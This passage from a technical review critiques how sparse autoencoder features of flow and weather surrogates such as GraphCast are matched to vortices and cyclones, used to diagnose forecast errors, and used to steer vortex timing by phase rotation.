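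Sliding layers are common near walls. *Rortex A New Vortex Vector Definition and Vorticity Tensor and Vector Decompositions* (2018) gives the example of smooth flow over a flat plate, where vorticity is large near the surface although nothing swirls. *A Relative Liutex Method for Vortex Identification* (2025) likewise concludes that vorticity alone cannot reliably separate vortices from strong shear. The cylinder simulations have this problem from the inlet onwards. Water enters with a parabolic speed profile, so in a channel of height H with peak speed U,

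u = 4Uy(H − y)/H²

|ω| = 4U|H − 2y|/H²

Vorticity is zero in the middle of the channel and greatest at the walls, before the water has even reached the cylinder.

A better mask would use a quantity that distinguishes rotation from shear. The Q-criterion, for example, compares the strength of local rotation with that of local stretching and shearing. It is 0 for the sliding flow above and 1 for the turning flow. One could also leave out the boundary nodes and score only the wake. If the SAE's lead over the embedding norm grew with these changes, the evidence for vortex features would be stronger than in the published table. If the lead disappeared, that would suggest it had come mostly from the flow near walls.

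### Chance agreement between smooth maps

Neighbouring nodes have similar vorticity and similar embeddings, so the 142 selected nodes count as far fewer than 142 independent observations. If a method picked nodes one by one at random, its precision would typically differ from 0.10 by about 0.024. If it picked random clumps of 20 nodes, each wholly inside or wholly outside the mask, it would make only about seven independent picks, and the typical difference would be 0.11. A precision of 0.70 is far above chance in both cases, but a feature with a weaker match could easily look significant if one ignored the clumping.

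Researchers who compare brain maps have the same problem, and they usually address it with a spin test. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* (Bazinet, Liu and Misic, 2025) describes projecting one map onto a sphere, rotating the sphere by a random angle, projecting the map back and measuring its correlation with the other map. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what correlations to expect from a map that is just as smooth but in the wrong place. The method is imperfect because projecting the folded brain onto a sphere distorts distances. In simulations reported in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a spin test that should have had a 5% false positive rate had rates between 5.7% and 12.3%, highest for the smoothest maps.

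We can't rotate maps of a channel with a hole in it, but we can slide one map across the other. Mrkvička, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics*, show that wrapping the map around at the edges produces too many false positives, because it joins places that were far apart. They keep only the area where the shifted and unshifted maps overlap, and rescale each result because a smaller overlap gives a noisier value. Koussis and colleagues propose another method, which works on surfaces with edges. It breaks the map into wave patterns that fit the surface, sorts them by wavelength, randomly mixes patterns of similar wavelength, and adds them up again. The new map is as smooth as the old one, but its peaks are elsewhere. The false positive rate stayed between 2.1% and 5.6%, although the method often missed real correlations between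 very smooth maps.

All of these tests would be too easy to pass in a cylinder flow. Mrkvička and colleagues assume that the fields have the same statistical properties everywhere, but a wake always begins at the cylinder. A feature that marked only the cylinder's surface would match the vorticity mask better in its true position than after almost any shift, so it would pass the test without responding to any vortex in the wake.

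Shifting in time avoids this. Every map stays in place, and the activations at step t are compared with the vorticity mask at step t + s, so the cylinder, the walls and the smoothness of the maps don't change. If a feature follows the moving vortices, its precision should peak at s = 0 and fall at other shifts within the cycle, whereas the precision of a feature that marks fixed places will hardly depend on s.

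A significance test based on this comparison must account for the wake's repetition. For shifts from −N to N steps, *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) rejects chance at the 5% level if the unshifted value is among the top 0.05(N + 1). With N = 240, it must be among the top 12 of 481. But in a flow that repeats exactly every 24 steps, 21 of those shifts (including zero) give the same perfect alignment, so even an ideal vortex feature cannot reliably pass. Small shifts are also a problem because they can leave signals partly aligned with the originals, as *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) finds for brain responses to natural stimuli. For the wake, one could measure the drop in precision within one cycle and test whether that drop recurs across the 100 simulations.

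Another option is to remove the effect of simple inputs before comparing the maps. In *Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression*, Wi, Kim and colleagues (2026) first predict a quantity from the variables they want to control for, then test whether the remainder is related to the variable of interest. Here, one would predict a feature's activation from speed, distance to the cylinder and node label, then compare the remainder with vorticity. Hu and Liu did not run a null test of this kind, in space or in time.

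### Separate places and separate mechanisms

Hu and Liu also map three of the ten features with the highest mean activation, marking the 100 most active nodes for each at four time steps. The three sets of nodes lie in different parts of the flow, and Hu and Liu conclude that the dictionary separates different physical phenomena.

Lack of overlap is weak evidence for this, because two random sets of 100 nodes from a mesh of 1,900 would share only about five. Each set's concentration in one region is more informative, but a single mechanism can act in two regions.

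The vortex street is an example. One row of vortices spins clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and both come from the same oscillation behind the cylinder. Suppose the surrogate represents this oscillation along a single direction d, so that the embedding at a node is

h = b + 5s·d

where s is close to 1 in a clockwise vortex, close to −1 in an anticlockwise one and 0 in calm water. An SAE cannot use negative activations, so it needs two features for this one direction. Feature A points along d and has activation 5s where s is positive. Feature B points along −d and has activation −5s where s is negative. Their maps never overlap, since A marks one row and B marks the other. A researcher who looked at the maps would report two phenomena, although the surrogate has one variable and the flow has one mechanism. PCA would need only one component, with positive scores in one row and negative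 scores in the other.

The later steering work also counts against a rule of one feature per mechanism. Hu and colleagues look for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency about a quarter of a cycle apart, and treat each pair as the sine and cosine of a single periodic mode. A wave that travels downstream has this form:

cos(qx − ft) = cos(qx) cos(ft) + sin(qx) sin(ft)

The two terms peak a quarter of a wavelength apart, but together they describe one moving pattern. Conversely, two mechanisms can be mistaken for one if they act in the same place, such as just behind the cylinder, where layers from both sides meet.

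Separating two mechanisms requires flows in which only one of them occurs. Below a certain inlet speed, the wake behind a cylinder is steady and shedding stops, but the sheared layers along the walls remain. One could run the solver and the surrogate just above and just below that speed and record the features in both flows. Below it, features A and B should disappear together, and a feature for wall shear should remain. The surrogate would have to be accurate at both speeds, which one can check against the solver before looking at any feature.

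## From marking a phenomenon to diagnosing a model

A feature can mark vortices perfectly and still not help find faults in a surrogate. In the phase drift that Hu and colleagues describe, the predicted vortices have the right shape but arrive late. A vortex feature would be active on these just as it would on vortices that arrive on time, so its activation map would look normal even though the forecast was wrong.

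A diagnostic feature has to predict where or why the forecast fails in cases that weren't used to find it. It has to be tested on new cases because a dictionary contains so many candidate features. Suppose a researcher has seven storm forecasts, three of them bad, and looks for a feature that is stronger in all three bad forecasts than in any of the others. A feature that ranked the storms at random would pass with probability 1/35, so about 117 of 4,096 such features would pass by chance.

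### The cyclone probe

The best-known result for GraphCast concerns marking. MacMillan and Ouellette took a crowdsourced dataset that outlines tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021 and transferred the outlines to GraphCast's mesh. For each feature they then fitted a logistic probe, which turns the activation z at a node into a probability that the node lies in a cyclone:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b)))

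The best feature, number 3243, reached an F1 of 0.48. The best single neuron reached 0.01, which they liken to random guessing.

These scores are hard to interpret because cyclones are so rare. There are about 10,000 nodes without a cyclone for every node with one, or roughly four cyclone nodes on the whole globe at a time. If a detector finds a share r of the cyclone nodes and raises a false alarm at a share f of the others, then

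precision = r/(r + 10,000f)

| Made-up detector | Cyclone nodes found | False alarms among other nodes | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every node | 100% | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Broad | 90% | 1.8% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Narrow | 48% | 0.0052% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

An F1 of 0.01 is therefore about 50 times the score from flagging every node. Even a neuron that flags 90% of cyclone nodes and only 2% of the others could score this low.

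The training loss adds to the problem because MacMillan and Ouellette balanced it so that the few cyclone nodes together count as much as all the others. A balanced probe gives 0.5 when an activation is equally common inside and outside cyclones, but the real chance of a cyclone at such a node is about 1 in 10,000. If the probe flags every node above 0.5, a neuron with a graded response will produce many false alarms. A sparse feature largely avoids them because it is zero almost everywhere. Choosing the best cut-off for each predictor on separate data, or comparing precision at every level of recall, would make the comparison fairer to the neuron.

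The labels may also lower the feature's score. MacMillan and Ouellette set the fractional labels of nodes on the edge of an outline to zero, so when a feature covers the whole storm, the nodes around the edge count as false alarms. For atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to coasts, the best single neuron scored 0.30, higher than one of the dictionaries. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the neuron follows water vapour. Atmospheric rivers also cover more of the map than cyclone cores, which raises F1 for the same rates of hits and false alarms. For blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts the usual weather, no feature scored above 0.1.

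MacMillan and Ouellette worry that a hurricane feature may only be thresholding vorticity at middle latitudes, and none of this settles the question. The comparison left out the obvious alternative, a rule that computes vorticity from GraphCast's input and flags every node above a threshold within a band of latitudes. If this rule also reached 0.48 on the same labels, feature 3243 would be a convenient label for strong rotation.

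### Position, intensity and pressure structure

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined several properties of the same storms in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They used 2,115 six-hourly time steps from 2018 and 2019, covering 205 cyclones, and trained five SAEs from different random starts at each of GraphCast's 16 layers. Each SAE has the same size and sparsity as MacMillan and Ouellette's main dictionary. The leading feature at layer 8 in their main dictionary, number 613, is the one whose active nodes best match the storms' positions.

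| Attribute | Comparison | Baseline | Median for feature 613 | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Active nodes against the area with winds of at least 34 knots (F1) | None | 0.512 | 18.5 |
| Intensity | Peak activation minus depth of the pressure anomaly, each scaled from 0 to 1 | A reading of zero | 0.180 | 703.1 |
| Pressure structure | Activation against low pressure around the storm (rank correlation) | None | 0.644 | 59.5 |

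The last column gives the effective number of features for each attribute, which measures how widely the attribute is spread over the dictionary. If feature i has a share pᵢ of the total score for an attribute, the effective number is 1/Σpᵢ². It equals 1 when one feature has the whole score and n when n features share it equally. Position and pressure structure overlap in an effective 4.4 features, so Liu and colleagues describe the organisation as distributed but partially bundled.

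The intensity result is weaker than it looks because the baseline is easy to beat. An error of 0 would mean perfect agreement, and the baseline, which always reads zero, has a median error of 0.252. Feature 613 has a median signed error of 0.180, so its median absolute error is at least 0.180. A constant reading of 0.126 would do better. Half of the true readings lie between 0 and 0.252, all within 0.126 of that constant, so its median error is at most 0.126. Feature 613 may still rise and fall with intensity, because the scaling to a range of 0 to 1 is crude, but this measure does not show it. The weak baseline may also explain why intensity seems to involve 703 features.

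Position and pressure structure have no baseline, so the length of the embedding, a single neuron or a plain pressure threshold might match either score. The position score also varies with the dictionary. Across the five SAEs at layer 8, the leading feature's score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and the main dictionary had the highest. Liu and colleagues compared how the attributes are spread over the four leading features of each dictionary, and found a similar pattern at all 16 layers. They did not pair individual directions between SAEs, which Patil and colleagues did.

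Their most informative result concerns timing. For each layer, they took the feature that best matched current storm positions, kept its activation fixed, and compared it with the storm six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the present position at least as well as the future one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the future position better, and from layer 9 the same was true of pressure structure. Intensity showed no clear shift. A feature that merely copied the input would not match the future better than the present, and choosing features by their match with the present should make this result less likely. The result suggests that the deeper features encode part of the forecast.

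That still isn't a diagnosis, because Liu and colleagues do not compare the features with GraphCast's errors, and they say that their readouts "establish correspondence rather than use". Their case study of Hurricane Dorian in 2019 contains a possible lead. Feature 613 was weak and patchy early in the storm's life. The feature's position score reached 0.846 at Dorian's height and declined again near the end. If GraphCast forecast storms worse when feature 613 missed them, those misses would be a useful warning.

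### Sea ice and inferred variables

Variables that GraphCast has to infer are a natural place to look for faults, because it can infer them wrongly. Sea-ice extent is the obvious example, but for features 1710 (Arctic) and 1437 (Antarctic), MacMillan and Ouellette report only a correlation with the ice record.

The yearly cycle makes this correlation easy to obtain. Two yearly sine waves whose peaks are d days apart have a correlation of cos(2πd/365), which is still 0.87 when the peaks are a month apart. A stricter comparison would subtract the average for each calendar day from both the feature and the ice record. If feature 1710 were unusually low in years with unusually little ice, it would follow the ice and not just the season.

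When the sea-ice feature indicates more ice than there is, GraphCast should forecast air that is too cold over the open water. If the gap between the feature and the ice record predicted temperature errors in later years, it would help explain those errors.

### Features and a known fault

GraphCast makes rapidly intensifying cyclones too weak, a documented fault that features might explain. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary to study this fault in seven such storms.

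Feature 3243 changes when the forecast fails. In a free forecast of Hurricane Ida, its total activation around the storm after 48 hours was about 115, compared with 213 when GraphCast received the real weather at every step. But the low activation may be a consequence of the fault, because errors carry over from step to step in a free forecast, and a storm that is already too weak will produce a weak cyclone feature. Recognizing that the activation is low also requires the real weather of the next two days, and by then the error is already visible on the pressure map.

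Gu and Last therefore looked for features that might contribute to the fault. They chose one associated with rising air, which they call the convection feature, and one associated with low-level vorticity. At every step they multiplied the part of each activation above its storm-free level by a factor α, then measured the error in the storm's central pressure. Their headline result for convection, a median error reduction of 51%, uses whichever α worked best for each storm in hindsight. They also chose α from the other six storms, which is the relevant test for a new storm:

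| Forecast | Median error, α chosen in hindsight (hPa) | Median error, α chosen from other storms (hPa) | Storms improved with α from other storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.40 | 6.40 | – |
| Convection feature | 2.37 | 7.43 | 5 of 7 |
| Vorticity feature | 2.54 | 2.54 | 7 of 7 |
| Statistical bias correction | – | 2.28 | 6 of 7 |

With α chosen from other storms, steering the convection feature makes the median error worse than doing nothing. Steering the vorticity feature still reduces the error, but slightly less than the bias correction, which adds the average error of the other six storms to the predicted pressure. The bias correction contains no information about what is wrong inside GraphCast, so a similar improvement from steering a feature does not show that the fault lies in that feature. GraphCast makes storms too shallow, so anything that deepens them will help. Gu and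 Last point out that changing the feature also changes the rest of the forecast storm, whereas the bias correction changes only the reported pressure. This helps more with controlling the forecast than with diagnosing the model.

Turning the features down gives better evidence that the forecast depends on them. Returning the convection feature to its storm-free level removed a median of 2.5 hPa of deepening, and doing the same to the vorticity feature removed 3.0 hPa. Lowering control features with a similar overall firing rate removed less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms these controls were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so lowering them hardly changed their activity.

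Another of their experiments comes closer to testing why the forecast fails. Gu and Last calculated how GraphCast's embeddings differ between a free forecast and a run with the real weather. They then added the average difference from the other six storms to each storm's forecast. This reduced the error for five of the seven storms, while adding each storm's own difference reduced it for only four. If the missing part of the embedding caused the error, a storm's own difference should work better than the average of the others, so Gu and Last call the test inconclusive.

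A fault may also lie in a feature with no weather label. Some of GraphCast's features are grid-locked, meaning they are active at the same mesh nodes whatever the weather. Setting one of these to zero raised the two-day error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19%, while removing a feature of similar coverage did almost nothing. Several other grid-locked features had smaller effects. Zero is far outside the feature's usual range at those nodes, so the increase in error may overstate its normal role. Even so, a search restricted to features that look like weather could miss the part of the network at fault.

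### Training a surrogate to mark its own errors

One can also train a network directly to point at its errors. Barwey, Kim and Maulik (2023), in *Interpretable A-posteriori Error Indication for Graph Neural Network Surrogate Models*, did this for flow over a backward-facing step, a sudden drop in the channel floor. They froze a trained surrogate and attached a module that scores each of 20,540 nodes along one learned direction and keeps those with the highest scores. This works like a single feature that training has shaped for a purpose. The kept nodes form a mask, and the loss includes a penalty

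λ/B, where B = (squared error inside the mask)/(total squared error)

so the module does better when its mask contains most of the error. Without the penalty, masks covering a quarter of the nodes held roughly half of the error. With one choice of λ, masks covering only a sixteenth of the nodes held close to half, about eight times their share, and the forecasts stayed similar to those of the original surrogate. The test flows had speeds that were not in the training set.

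However, the module also changes the forecast, so it can raise B by making new errors. If half of a total error of 10 lies inside the mask, B is 0.5, and adding another 10 there raises B to 0.75. Larger values of λ did make the forecasts worse. Measuring how much of the *original* surrogate's error lies inside the same mask would distinguish existing errors from those the module adds. *FIGNN* (Raut, Maulik and Barwey, 2025) extends the method to a separate mask for each predicted variable, such as temperature or humidity. Its B is the squared error inside the mask, not divided by the total, which rewards additional error there even more directly.

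The error masks are least reliable in long forecasts, where a warning would be most useful. During rollout, the share of the error inside them fell back towards that of masks trained without the penalty. Barwey and colleagues also noticed that the masks broke up into small fragments as errors accumulated. The number of fragments rose along with the error, including on two shapes absent from training, a ramp and a cube. But the cube's errors were ten times larger than those of the other flows, while its fragment counts followed a similar course, so the count may show when a forecast is deteriorating but not how bad it is.

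For robots, *Beyond Task Success* relates SAE features to failures more loosely. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared seven robot controllers, some of which predict how the scene will change before or while they act. They sorted SAE features into memorised, reactive and predictive ones. They argue that controllers with more predictive features handle objects better, but the pattern is uneven. In LingBot-VA, 53% of the features in the part that represents the future are predictive, compared with 6% in Cosmos, yet Cosmos disturbed the wrong objects far less (0.011 against 0.157 in average displacement). The study tested LingBot-VA only on the long tasks, so this comparison is rough. Mai and colleagues call their evidence associative. A failure detector would have to predict whether an attempt will fail from activations early in that attempt.

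### Cheaper diagnostics

Any feature-based alarm has to compete with methods that need no dictionary. The cheapest is to check whether the forecast obeys known equations. Water in the cylinder flow is incompressible, so at every point

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

and a large residual indicates an error without any need for the true flow. MacMillan and Ouellette calculate similar residuals for GraphCast, using conservation of mass and the balance between pressure and gravity. The gravity check is only approximate near a hurricane, where air accelerates upwards, and even the ERA5 record departs from the balance slightly. Residuals also cannot detect phase drift. With a steady inflow, a wake that is 12 steps late satisfies the equations exactly as well as a punctual one.

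Ensemble spread can sometimes reveal phase drift. It measures how far forecasts diverge across several slightly different starting states or several trained surrogates. If small differences in the starting state change the vortex timing, the spread will be large. But the spread does not reveal errors that all members share. If every member made a hurricane 20 hPa too shallow, the spread would still be small.

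Gradient attribution measures how strongly an output, such as a storm's central pressure, responds to a small change in each input. This can show that a forecast depends on an implausible region, which might explain a failure. But a correct forecast can be just as sensitive as a wrong one. Raut and colleagues object that such maps have no quantitative link to forecast error and that users are left to interpret them. The same objection applies to a feature map until someone compares it with the forecast errors.

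### A test of diagnostic value

GraphCast's weak cyclones would make a good test. Liu and colleagues' SAEs suit it because both they and the GraphCast version used were trained on data ending in 2017. One could count a two-day forecast as a failure if its central pressure is at least 10 hPa higher than in ERA5, the record GraphCast is trained to reproduce. ERA5 itself makes the strongest storms too shallow, by more than 40 hPa in Gu and Last's seven cases, but that error is in the record rather than in GraphCast.

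Storms from 2018 and 2019 would serve to choose features and fit the alarm, and storms from 2020 and 2021 to test it. Each storm should contribute one forecast, since forecasts six hours apart are nearly copies. The test must also include storms that GraphCast predicted well, which Gu and Last's selection of rapidly intensifying storms cannot guarantee. All predictors would use only what is available when the forecast is issued:

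- the storm's current pressure and latitude, and the deepening that GraphCast predicts;
- equation residuals, ensemble spread and the size of the gradient;
- the embedding norm, and a linear probe trained on the raw embeddings;
- a frozen random dictionary of the same size;
- the trained SAE's features.

The score could be the share of forecast failures caught when the alarm is allowed to flag one storm in ten. Flagging storms at random would catch 10% of failures on average. The features would have diagnostic value if adding them to the best combination of the other predictors raised this share on the test storms. Two years contain about 200 cyclones. If a fifth of the forecasts fail, there are 40 failures, and a catch rate of 30% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A lead of five points would therefore be weak evidence of improvement, and seven storms are far too few for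 this test.

An alarm that passed its test would predict which forecasts fail, but it wouldn't explain why. To test an explanation, one could set the suspect feature to the value it has when GraphCast receives the real weather. If the explanation is right, forecasts should improve most for the storms in which the feature was furthest from that value, and hardly change for storms that GraphCast already predicted well.

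The cylinder surrogate allows a larger test because the solver can produce as many new flows as needed. One could record the features during the first 50 steps of a rollout and use them to predict how many steps late the vortices will be at step 300. The score would be the average error on flows with new cylinder sizes and positions. The main baseline would be the lag at step 50 multiplied by six.

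## Steering by phase rotation in cylinder flow

When a surrogate predicts vortices too late, an operator would like to shift them earlier without retraining the model. Hu and colleagues tried this on a MeshGraphNet with frozen weights. They edited the embeddings for its forecast of one cylinder flow to make the vortices arrive eight frames earlier, about a third of a shedding cycle. Editing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features closed 26.1% of the gap between the original forecast and the shifted one, compared with 16.0% for principal components and 4.1% for the raw embedding.

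SAE features performed best in every setting that Hu and colleagues tried. The 26.1% is harder to evaluate, because weakening the vortices without moving them could have closed more of the gap.

### Drift in long rollouts

Surrogates for wakes do drift in this way. *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes* (2026) examines surrogates that compress each flow field to a few numbers and predict how those numbers change. It compares forty copies of one such predictor, trained on the same data from different random starts. All forty had almost the same one-step error, but over a rollout the error grew by an average factor of 5.7 (standard deviation 4.0), and in every copy more than 95% of it was phase error. Neither the one-step error nor the predicted shedding frequency showed which copies would drift most. Developers therefore cannot avoid drift by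 choosing the model with the best one-step score, which makes a correction after training attractive.

Graph-based surrogates have a similar problem. In *ONE CYLinder*, Michel, Campos and colleagues (2026) trained them on flows in three ranges of Reynolds number, which is flow speed times cylinder diameter divided by viscosity. Higher values give more irregular wakes. In the lowest range, three versions of their model had one-step errors within 10% of each other, but their average errors over 600 steps ranged from 0.052 to 0.073. The forecasts stayed stable and the wakes looked plausible. In the highest range, the models increasingly failed to match the amplitude of the oscillation as well as its phase. Hu and colleagues' method doesn't change amplitude, by design, so it could correct only the phase error.

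### Rotating pairs of features

To move an oscillation in time, one needs to know whether it is rising or falling as well as its current value. A second signal a quarter of a cycle behind the first supplies this information. For an oscillation cos(ft) and an advance φ,

cos(ft + φ) = cos φ cos(ft) − sin φ sin(ft)

so anyone who has both the cosine and the sine can compute the wave at any other phase. If a cycle lasts 24 frames, an advance of eight frames is φ = 120°. Hu and colleagues therefore look for pairs of features that behave like a cosine and a sine.

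They work on a stretch of 121 frames starting at frame 140, when the shedding has become regular. For each feature, they average the activation over all mesh nodes, which gives one number x(t) per frame. They then apply the Hilbert transform, which delays every oscillation by a quarter of its cycle and so turns cos(ft) into sin(ft). If x̂(t) is the transformed series, the feature's phase is

θ(t) = arctan(x̂(t)/x(t))

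with the signs of x̂ and x deciding the quadrant. Two features qualify as a pair if both oscillate strongly, their frequencies nearly match and their phases differ by about 90°. Hu and colleagues rank the qualifying pairs by how steady the phase difference is, how strongly the features oscillate, how long their decoder directions are, and how much their locations overlap.

One pair Hu and colleagues show in detail has a lag of about 89°, very close to the ideal. Its coherence is 0.81, where 1 would mean the phase difference never changes. If the differences follow a bell curve, 0.81 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 37°, or two and a half frames. That is large compared with an intended shift of eight frames, although they call the deviation small and stable.

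Each feature has a separate activation at every node and frame, so the next step is to compress it. Hu and colleagues subtract the feature's time average μ(n) at each node n and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the spatial patterns that best reproduce what remains. They keep eight patterns Φₘ, each with a coefficient Cₘ that changes over time:

z(t, n) ≈ μ(n) + C₁(t)Φ₁(n) + … + C₈(t)Φ₈(n)

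Eight numbers per frame now stand in for roughly 1,900. For a pair of features i and j, the edit rotates each coefficient of i against the matching coefficient of j:

C′ᵢₘ = cos φ · Cᵢₘ − sin φ · Cⱼₘ

C′ⱼₘ = sin φ · Cᵢₘ + cos φ · Cⱼₘ

The angle can vary during the forecast. Apart from a scaling of the cosine terms, it has the form

φ(t) = at + b + w₁ cos(2πt/121) + … + w₆ cos(12πt/121)

The constant b corrects a fixed lag, and the slope a corrects vortex shedding that is slightly too slow or too fast in the surrogate. The cosines allow for slower, uneven drift. Each pair has eight tunable parameters of its own, so an edit with four to eight pairs has 32 to 64 parameters.

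After the rotation, Hu and colleagues rebuild the activations, convert them back into embeddings and run the frozen decoder on each frame. They tune the angles to minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

- the squared difference between the steered velocities u and the target velocities u*;
- the squared difference between their frame-to-frame changes, to discourage jitter;
- the squared curvature of φ(t), to keep the angle smooth;
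- the squared change in the embeddings, to limit the size of the edit.

The reported task requires little of this flexibility. The target is always eight frames ahead, so the ideal correction is a constant angle. The results therefore cannot show how well the method follows a growing lag.

### Conditions for an exact time shift

Hu and colleagues state that the rotation moves an oscillation in time without altering its amplitude. This is true when the two coefficients have equal amplitudes, so that they trace a circle when plotted against each other. Suppose instead that Cᵢ = 2 cos(ft) and Cⱼ = sin(ft). A quarter-cycle advance should give 2 cos(ft + 90°) and sin(ft + 90°). The rotation gives

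C′ᵢ = −sin(ft) = cos(ft + 90°)

C′ⱼ = 2 cos(ft) = 2 sin(ft + 90°)

The timing is right, but one feature is now half as strong as it should be and the other twice as strong. At angles that are not multiples of 90°, unequal amplitudes also make the timing wrong. Hu and colleagues plot an example that traces an ellipse. They describe the rotation as moving the flow along that ellipse, but it turns the whole ellipse. Dividing each coefficient by its amplitude before the rotation and multiplying by the same amplitude afterwards would remove this error.

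The signs of the spatial patterns could cause more trouble. Reversing the signs of both Φₘ and Cₘ leaves a feature's activation unchanged, so a singular value decomposition can return either version. But if Cⱼ is −sin(ft) instead of sin(ft), the same rotation gives

C′ᵢ = cos φ cos(ft) + sin φ sin(ft) = cos(ft − φ)

and the oscillation moves backwards. The eight coefficients of a pair share one angle, and the published formulas include no step that aligns their signs. Some patterns may therefore advance while others fall back. This would hold down the scores of all three representations, and it may be one reason why even the best of them leaves about three quarters of the gap.

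### Results on one test flow

Hu and colleagues applied the rotation to SAE features, principal components and the raw embedding. They also tried three static edits on the ten SAE features that best combined strong oscillation, a large decoder effect and a single clear frequency. These edits were scaling the activation, adding a constant to it, and clamping it to a fixed value.

Their main score is the share of the squared error that steering removes, measured on the velocity along the channel:

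gap closed = 1 − MSE(steered, target)/MSE(unsteered, target)

They also report nRMSE, the root-mean-square error divided by the target's own root-mean-square value, and the correlation between steered and target velocities.

| Edit | Gap closed | Gap closed in the wake | nRMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, SAE | 26.1% | 35.0% | 0.993 | 0.468 |
| Rotation, PCA | 16.0% | 21.0% | 1.058 | 0.367 |
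| Rotation, raw embedding | 4.1% | 7.5% | 1.131 | 0.359 |
| Scaling, SAE | −118.6% | −81.4% | 1.707 | 0.133 |
| Additive, SAE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.154 | 0.338 |
| Clamping, SAE | −494.1% | −149.6% | 2.814 | 0.056 |

A negative value means the edit moved the forecast further from the target. The wake here is a rectangle of 389 nodes behind the cylinder.

We can convert the percentages into frames if we assume that the flow has a single frequency and repeats every 24 frames, and that steering shifts the whole wake in time without changing its strength. The squared error is then proportional to sin²(ψ/2), where ψ is the remaining lag, which starts at 120°, or eight frames. By this calculation, which Hu and colleagues do not make, closing 26.1% of the gap leaves a lag of about 96°, so the SAE edit advances the wake by about 1.6 frames. The PCA edit advances it by about 1.0 frame and the raw edit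 by about 0.3.

### What an nRMSE of 1 means

All three rotations brought the forecast closer to the target, because their nRMSEs are below the unsteered forecast's 1.154. Hu and colleagues instead set the threshold for improvement at 1, and so call the SAE edit, the only one below 1, the only genuinely corrective one. The unsteered value follows from their own table, where the additive edit has an nRMSE of 1.154 and closed 0.0% of the gap. The other rows agree with this value to within rounding; for example, an nRMSE of 0.993 gives 1 − (0.993/1.154)² = 0.26, or 26% of the gap closed.

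An nRMSE of 1 is the score for predicting zero everywhere, because the error is then the target itself. By arithmetic, that prediction closes

1 − 1/1.154² = 24.9%

of the gap, only 1.2 percentage points less than the SAE edit. What a prediction of zero means physically depends on whether Hu and colleagues removed the mean before calculating the error, which they do not say. If they used the full velocity, zero means still water. If they subtracted the time average at each node, zero means a steady wake with no vortex shedding.

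Other benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by explicitly subtracting a mean. *The Well* (2024) divides the error by the target's variation around its spatial mean, so a score above 1 is worse than predicting that mean. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025) uses the same score because ordinary nRMSE gives too little weight to errors in non-negative fields such as pressure and density.

The zero-mean values in the cylinder surrogate may have another source. Pfaff and colleagues trained MeshGraphNet to output the change in momentum from one step to the next, normalised to zero mean and unit variance over the dataset. In a periodic flow, these changes average to zero over a cycle before normalisation. If Hu and colleagues scored the decoder's output directly, an output of zero would represent a flow that had nearly stopped changing. They describe the output as velocity but do not explain how they converted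 the steered changes back into velocities.

### Damping in place of moving

Squared error tends to favour weak oscillations when the timing is uncertain. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty: a forecast storm in the wrong place counts once as a false storm and again as a missed one, so a forecast with no storm can score better. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a formula for the effect. If the target has zero mean and a variance of 1, and the forecast has amplitude s and correlation ρ with the target, then

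MSE = s² + 1 − 2sρ

The error is lowest when s = ρ, so a forecast with a correlation of 0.3 with the target has the smallest error when its amplitude is 0.3 of the true amplitude.

Applied to the cylinder flow, the formula gives a baseline that Hu and colleagues did not include. The target is the same forecast shifted by eight frames, so the two have nearly the same amplitude and s is 1. Assume for now that the mean was removed. The unsteered nRMSE of 1.154 then implies

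1.154² = 2 − 2ρ, so ρ ≈ 0.334

which is close to the reported correlation of 0.338. Damping the oscillation to a third of its strength lowers the squared error from 1.332 to 0.888. That closes 33% of the gap, more than the SAE edit, and doesn't move a single vortex.

| Forecast | nRMSE | Gap closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.154 | 0% | Additive row |
| Zero everywhere | 1 | 24.9% | Arithmetic |
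| SAE rotation | 0.993 | 26.1% | Reported |
| Oscillation damped to a third | 0.943 | 33% | Arithmetic, mean removed |

If Hu and colleagues did not remove the mean, damping each node towards its time average works even better. The gap closed depends only on differences between forecasts, so a steady part shared by all of them cancels out, but it still counts towards the target's root-mean-square value. The oscillation must then produce the same error with less energy, so its agreement with the target must be below 0.334, and damping helps more when that agreement is lower.

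Some steady part of the flow probably remains. A pure oscillation shifted by exactly a third of a cycle has a correlation of cos 120° = −0.5 with the original, which would give an nRMSE of √3, or 1.73, rather than 1.154. Either about 56% of the target's mean square comes from a steady flow, or the cycle is considerably longer than 24 frames. In the first case, removing the oscillation would close two thirds of the gap, and a wake with no vortices would get the same score as one whose vortices had moved four of the required eight frames.

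The rotation method can produce damping even though it aims to preserve amplitude, because it edits only some of the features. Suppose that the selected pairs carry a third of the oscillation at a node and that the optimiser turns them by half a cycle. The total becomes

(2/3) cos(ft) + (1/3) cos(ft + 180°) = (1/3) cos(ft)

The steered oscillation has a third of the original amplitude and exactly the original phase. The first two terms of the loss are squared errors, so they reward this outcome, and no term requires the amplitude to stay the same.

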